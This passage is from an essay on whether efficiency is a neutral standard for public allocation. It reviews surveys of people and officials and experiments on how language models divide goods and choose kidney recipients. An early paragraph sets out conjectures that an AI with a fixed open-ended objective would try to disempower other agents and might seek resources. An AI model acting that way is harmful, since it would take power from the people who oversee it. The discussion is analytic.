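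An uncertain system also needs a rule for acting. Eckersley lists several, including doing nothing, choosing at random, looking for a better option and asking a person. One of his suggestions is to take the action most likely to be best if it leads by some margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. Suppose the region gives a 50 per cent chance to the first pair of weights in the table, 30 per cent to the second and 20 per cent to the third. P3 is then most likely to be the best plan, by 20 points. The software would choose P3 if the required margin were 15 points and ask an official if it were 25.

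The software could instead average each plan's scores across the three pairs of weights, which makes P2 the best plan by a tiny margin, $283 million to $283.4 million. If the software first converts the scores from dollars into deaths, by dividing each by *v*, P3 has the best average, at 139 against 144 for P2. Both calculations use the same probabilities and forecasts, but the conversion changes how much each pair of weights influences the average. The forecasts provide no basis for deciding which version is fairer.

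Eckersley ends with two conjectures about powerful AI systems. The first is that a system with a certain and open-ended objective will nearly always try to disempower other agents, since they might get in its way. The second is that a system with an uncertain objective won't do this unless those agents threaten a wide range of goals. He compares this with politics, where totalitarian movements have often been very sure of themselves. The conjectures are plausible but unproven, and the second is open to a fairly strong objection. A system with an uncertain objective may still try to acquire more money and computing power, because they would help with almost any goal.

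## What people and language models choose when they allocate

Officials who can't decide how much weight to give deaths, conflict and waste might look at what people already choose, or ask a language model for a recommendation without giving it any weights. The claim that efficiency is neutral would gain some support if people who disagree about most things wanted efficiency even when it made something else worse, or if models' recommendations followed a standard that all those people shared.

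Agreement alone wouldn't prove that a standard is neutral. The citizens who chose dialysis patients in Seattle could have agreed about the value of churchgoing simply because they were similar people. Disagreement is more informative, because if many people understand a choice and still reject the efficient option, then not everyone already accepts efficiency as the aim. A philosopher could argue that they ought to accept it, but she would need to give reasons, which they could dispute.

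### What Americans want from a nursing home

Jo and Meier (2024), in *Public Perceptions of the Administrative Values Tradeoff*, surveyed 1,600 Americans online about an imaginary public nursing home. Everyone read that the average home in the state had three stars out of five for quality, cost $9,034 a month per resident, had 80 per cent of its residents on Medicaid and held monthly meetings with a council of patients and families. The researchers randomly varied the same four attributes of the imaginary home and asked respondents to rate from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to place a relative there.

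| Change in the home | Value it represents | Effect on willingness |
|---|---|---|
| One more star | Effectiveness | +1.05 |
| Weekly council meetings instead of yearly ones | Participation | +0.52 |
| $8,131 a month instead of $9,937 | Efficiency | +0.34 |
| 96% of residents on Medicaid instead of 64% | Equity | +0.12 (not statistically significant) |

Weekly meetings had a larger effect on willingness than saving $1,806 a month, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. If willingness rises in a straight line with savings, the meetings were worth about $2,700 a month to these respondents, and an extra star was worth about $5,600. But the respondents weren't spending real money, and they were younger and better educated than Americans in general.

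"Efficiency" here means low cost. By Simon's criterion, an extra star at the same price is also a gain in efficiency, so the results don't show that the public rejects efficiency. They suggest that people would object to a manager who pursued it mainly by cutting costs, which is what Mintzberg feared managers would do.

Jo and Meier also tested whether the effect of one value depended on another, and found that it did only for cost and participation. They interpret this as the public valuing participation less when costs rise, but their figures seem to show the opposite. Weekly meetings raised a three-star home's rating for participation by about 0.78 standard deviations if the home was expensive and 0.55 if it was cheap. There was no similar effect on willingness to use the home. Since nobody had to give up meetings to save money, the experiment is a better measure of how much people like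 each feature than of what they would sacrifice.

The equity result is hard to interpret. The share of residents on Medicaid had no detectable effect even on how fair respondents thought the home was, although 94 per cent remembered the figure correctly. Jo and Meier accept that this part of the experiment didn't work, perhaps because respondents confused Medicaid with Medicare or didn't see the figure as a sign of fairness.

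### More lives or a test for everyone

*Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in a Setting of Budget Constraints* (Ubel, DeKay and colleagues, 1996), an older survey, asked people to choose between two screening tests for bowel cancer. The budget would pay for either a cheap test for everyone, which would save 1,000 lives, or a better test for half the population, which would save 1,100. Among prospective jurors, 56 per cent chose the cheap test, as did 53 per cent of medical ethicists and 41 per cent of experts in medical decision-making.

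Even when the question was about preventing deaths, the proposal's most popular target, each group was fairly evenly divided. If a lottery decided who got the better test, offering it would give everyone a higher chance of survival, so Heath's *ex ante* argument would favour it. Many respondents evidently cared about something else, such as not leaving half the population out. In a 2000 follow-up, Ubel and colleagues found less support for the cheaper test when it, too, could reach only part of the population. This suggests that some people's concern for equality depends on whether a programme can include everybody.

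### Where senior officials place themselves

Heath wants unelected officials to rely on efficiency because he thinks it is less controversial than equality. In *Equity or Efficiency?*, Fernández-Gutiérrez and Van de Walle analyse a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which senior officials in 14 European countries could place themselves on a scale from 1 (equity) to 7 (efficiency). Of the 4,866 officials in the sample, 614 left the question blank. The rest averaged 3.55, slightly on the equity side of the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 1.62.

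National averages ranged from 3.0 in Lithuania and 3.1 in Sweden to 4.2 in the Netherlands and 4.4 in Hungary. Education and rank made less difference. After adjustment for country and other factors, officials with a degree in business or economics were 0.15 points closer to efficiency than those outside business, law, the social sciences and the humanities. Officials at the third level of an organisation were 0.27 points closer to equity than those at the top. The survey can't show whether studying economics changes people's values or attracts people who already care more about efficiency.

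Fernández-Gutiérrez and Van de Walle also report that Scandinavian officials lean strongly towards equity. But Norway and Denmark both average 3.4, almost the same as Germany's 3.3, so this finding depends on adjusting for how left-wing each country's population is. Such adjustments are fragile with only 14 countries.

The question was also abstract. Le Grand would say it makes little sense, since an official can pursue equity efficiently. Respondents may also have meant different things by "equity" and "efficiency". An official may choose "efficiency" because her office has too little of it, which may be one reason southern Europeans leaned that way. The answers therefore can't be used to predict how anyone would spend a budget, but they do show that the people who would have to apply an efficiency standard disagree widely about how much efficiency should count against equity.

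### Dividing a few goods fairly

Herreiner and Puppe (2007) gave people small problems about dividing goods. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) put the same ten problems to four language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem.

One problem involves three items and 5 units of money. I have given the three people names:

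| Value to | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Luis | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Wen | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Three reasonable aims lead to different divisions.

| Aim | Who gets what | Benefit to Nadia, Luis and Wen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Item 1 to Nadia, item 2 and the money to Luis, item 3 to Wen | 45, 45, 45 | 135 |
| No envy | The same items, but the money to Wen | 45, 40, 50 | 135 |
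| Largest total | Items 1 and 3 to Wen, item 2 to Luis, the money to Nadia | 5, 40, 95 | 140 |

In the equal division, Wen would rather have Nadia's item, which is worth 50 to him. Giving him the money removes his envy but makes him better off than the others. Among people, 55.1 per cent chose the equal division and 12.7 per cent chose the envy-free division in the table. GPT-4o produced the equal division only 8 per cent of the time and Gemini 2 per cent, and the other two models never did.

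Across all ten problems, many answers met several standards. The next table shows the share of answers that met only one fairness standard, or were efficient but met no fairness standard. Where a figure wasn't among the five most common results, the table gives its upper limit.

| | Perfect equality only | No envy only | Pareto efficient, but not the largest total | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
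| People | 12.4% | 9.9% | 8.8% | at most 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | at most 7.9% | at most 7.9% | 20.4% | 11.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | at most 7.7% | 12.9% | 14.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | at most 6.4% | at most 6.4% | 26.0% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | at most 5.1% | 19.0% | 16.8% | 11.6% |

The human answers count against the claim that everyone accepts the Pareto principle. In nearly all the problems, the most equal division wasn't Pareto efficient. In one such problem, 32.6 per cent of people chose perfect equality, although another division would have made somebody better off and nobody worse off. Some of them may not have noticed the better division, since they had to work out the possibilities themselves. In two other problems, people and models often threw away an item that nobody valued highly, because giving it to one person would have made another envious.

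The models' answers changed when Hosseini and Khanna let them choose from a list of four or five divisions. GPT-4o then picked perfect equality more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70 per cent of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still almost never picked it. The models' explanations suggest one reason for the change. When they had to construct a division, they often gave each item in turn to whoever valued it most, which seldom produces equality. An official who saw only the first set of answers might conclude that GPT-4o preferred efficiency to equality, though the second set could suggest the opposite. Even changing the order of the people or items could change the answers.

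### Who should get the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how nine language models and people chose between two imaginary patients. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B, and several versions of Gemini and DeepSeek. In the first test, the patients differed in age (18 to 90), alcohol consumption (none to two drinks a day) and number of dependents (none to two). Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. Most people also favoured patients with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured those with fewer, and some other models were inconsistent.

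A second test used the eight patient profiles from Freedman and colleagues' work on kidney exchange. The 289 human respondents generally gave age more weight than drinking, while many models gave drinking more weight. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of age or health. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whereas people sometimes preferred an older patient to a young heavy drinker who had had cancer. These four models behaved as if they were following a strict priority order, though they had not been given one.

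When one patient was better on every count, more than 90 per cent of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. When people were divided, most models often chose differently from the majority. They gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours she could work afterwards, and less to how long she had waited. A hospital that relied on such a model might favour patients who could return to full-time work, even if no one had decided that it should.

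Each model's answers also varied much less than people's answers did. In the first test, 17.3 per cent of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 per cent of each model's answers. Sixty answers from one model are more like one person answering 60 times than 60 people answering once, so the low variation isn't evidence of consensus.

Dickerson and colleagues then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it at similar rates across pairs of patients, but the models rarely used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, though much less than people did. Replacing the coin option with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall, though it changed how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to choose. Training four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions helped them predict people's choices,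 and the best of them improved from 58 to 77 per cent accuracy. After similar training with the coin option included, the models used it more often, but still missed over 75 per cent of the cases in which a person had chosen to flip a coin.

These choices were hypothetical, and the patients were much simpler than real ones. People might choose differently if they had to explain the decision to the patient who didn't get the kidney.

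### Newer models and different questions

No one seems to have repeated either study exactly on models released in 2026, but related experiments have tested newer systems. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce asked 12 models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, to choose between a kidney patient who had never harmed her own health and one who had drunk heavily, smoked or taken drugs. In an earlier study of people, 67.6 per cent gave the kidney to the first patient. Models with extended reasoning did so only 9.4 per cent of the time, and those without it 24.7 per cent. Most models nearly always chose at random instead.

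In a related test, the models rated such patients as responsible for their behaviour to almost the same degree as people did, averaging 4.43 out of 5 against 4.42, so the models weren't ignoring the second patient's behaviour. But they rated using it to allocate the kidney as more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people.

Earlier models rarely flipped a coin, so this looks like a reversal. Hosseini and colleagues attribute it to the scenario, in which the patients differed only in behaviour that didn't affect how well a transplant would work. The models also differed, so the comparison can't show how much newer training contributed. Choosing at random takes a side in the dispute about whether patients should bear the consequences of their choices, though it may look neutral, and most people in the human study took the other side.

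*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared another group of models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, with 150 people. Each participant imagined being one of four pirates who had divided ten items of treasure. In one version, they could see what each pirate's share was worth to its owner and could offer to swap. When a swap would have left both pirates at least as well off, people chose one less than half the time, while every model did so more than 80 per cent of the time. A substantial fraction of people also chose swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

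People may have missed some good swaps because they didn't check the figures carefully. But an allocator that made every mutually beneficial swap for them would often do something they hadn't chosen. More advanced models weren't better at predicting people's answers. GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61 per cent of individual answers, while Phi-4, a much smaller model, matched 67 per cent.

People's answers depended heavily on the question. They said their share was acceptable 73 per cent of the time when asked directly, but kept it only 31 per cent of the time when offered a swap. These answers are compatible, since someone can find her share acceptable and still want a better one. The written reasoning of three models changed similarly. When the question was whether a share was acceptable, their reasoning often included comparisons with an equal share or with what others had. It was mostly about the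 model's own gain when the question was whether to swap, unless the model already had the share it valued most.

Other tasks also produced different standards. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) reports that when 20 models distributed tasks among members of a community, most favoured total productivity, which led to severe inequality. Limiting the length of their answers could change how they allocated. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), all 11 models chose justice most often when choosing between principles of medical ethics, usually in the form of equal shares. The two studies used different tasks and may have used different models, so they don't show that one system would switch between these standards. But a government can't assume that a model has a neutral standard just because nobody told it which standard to use.
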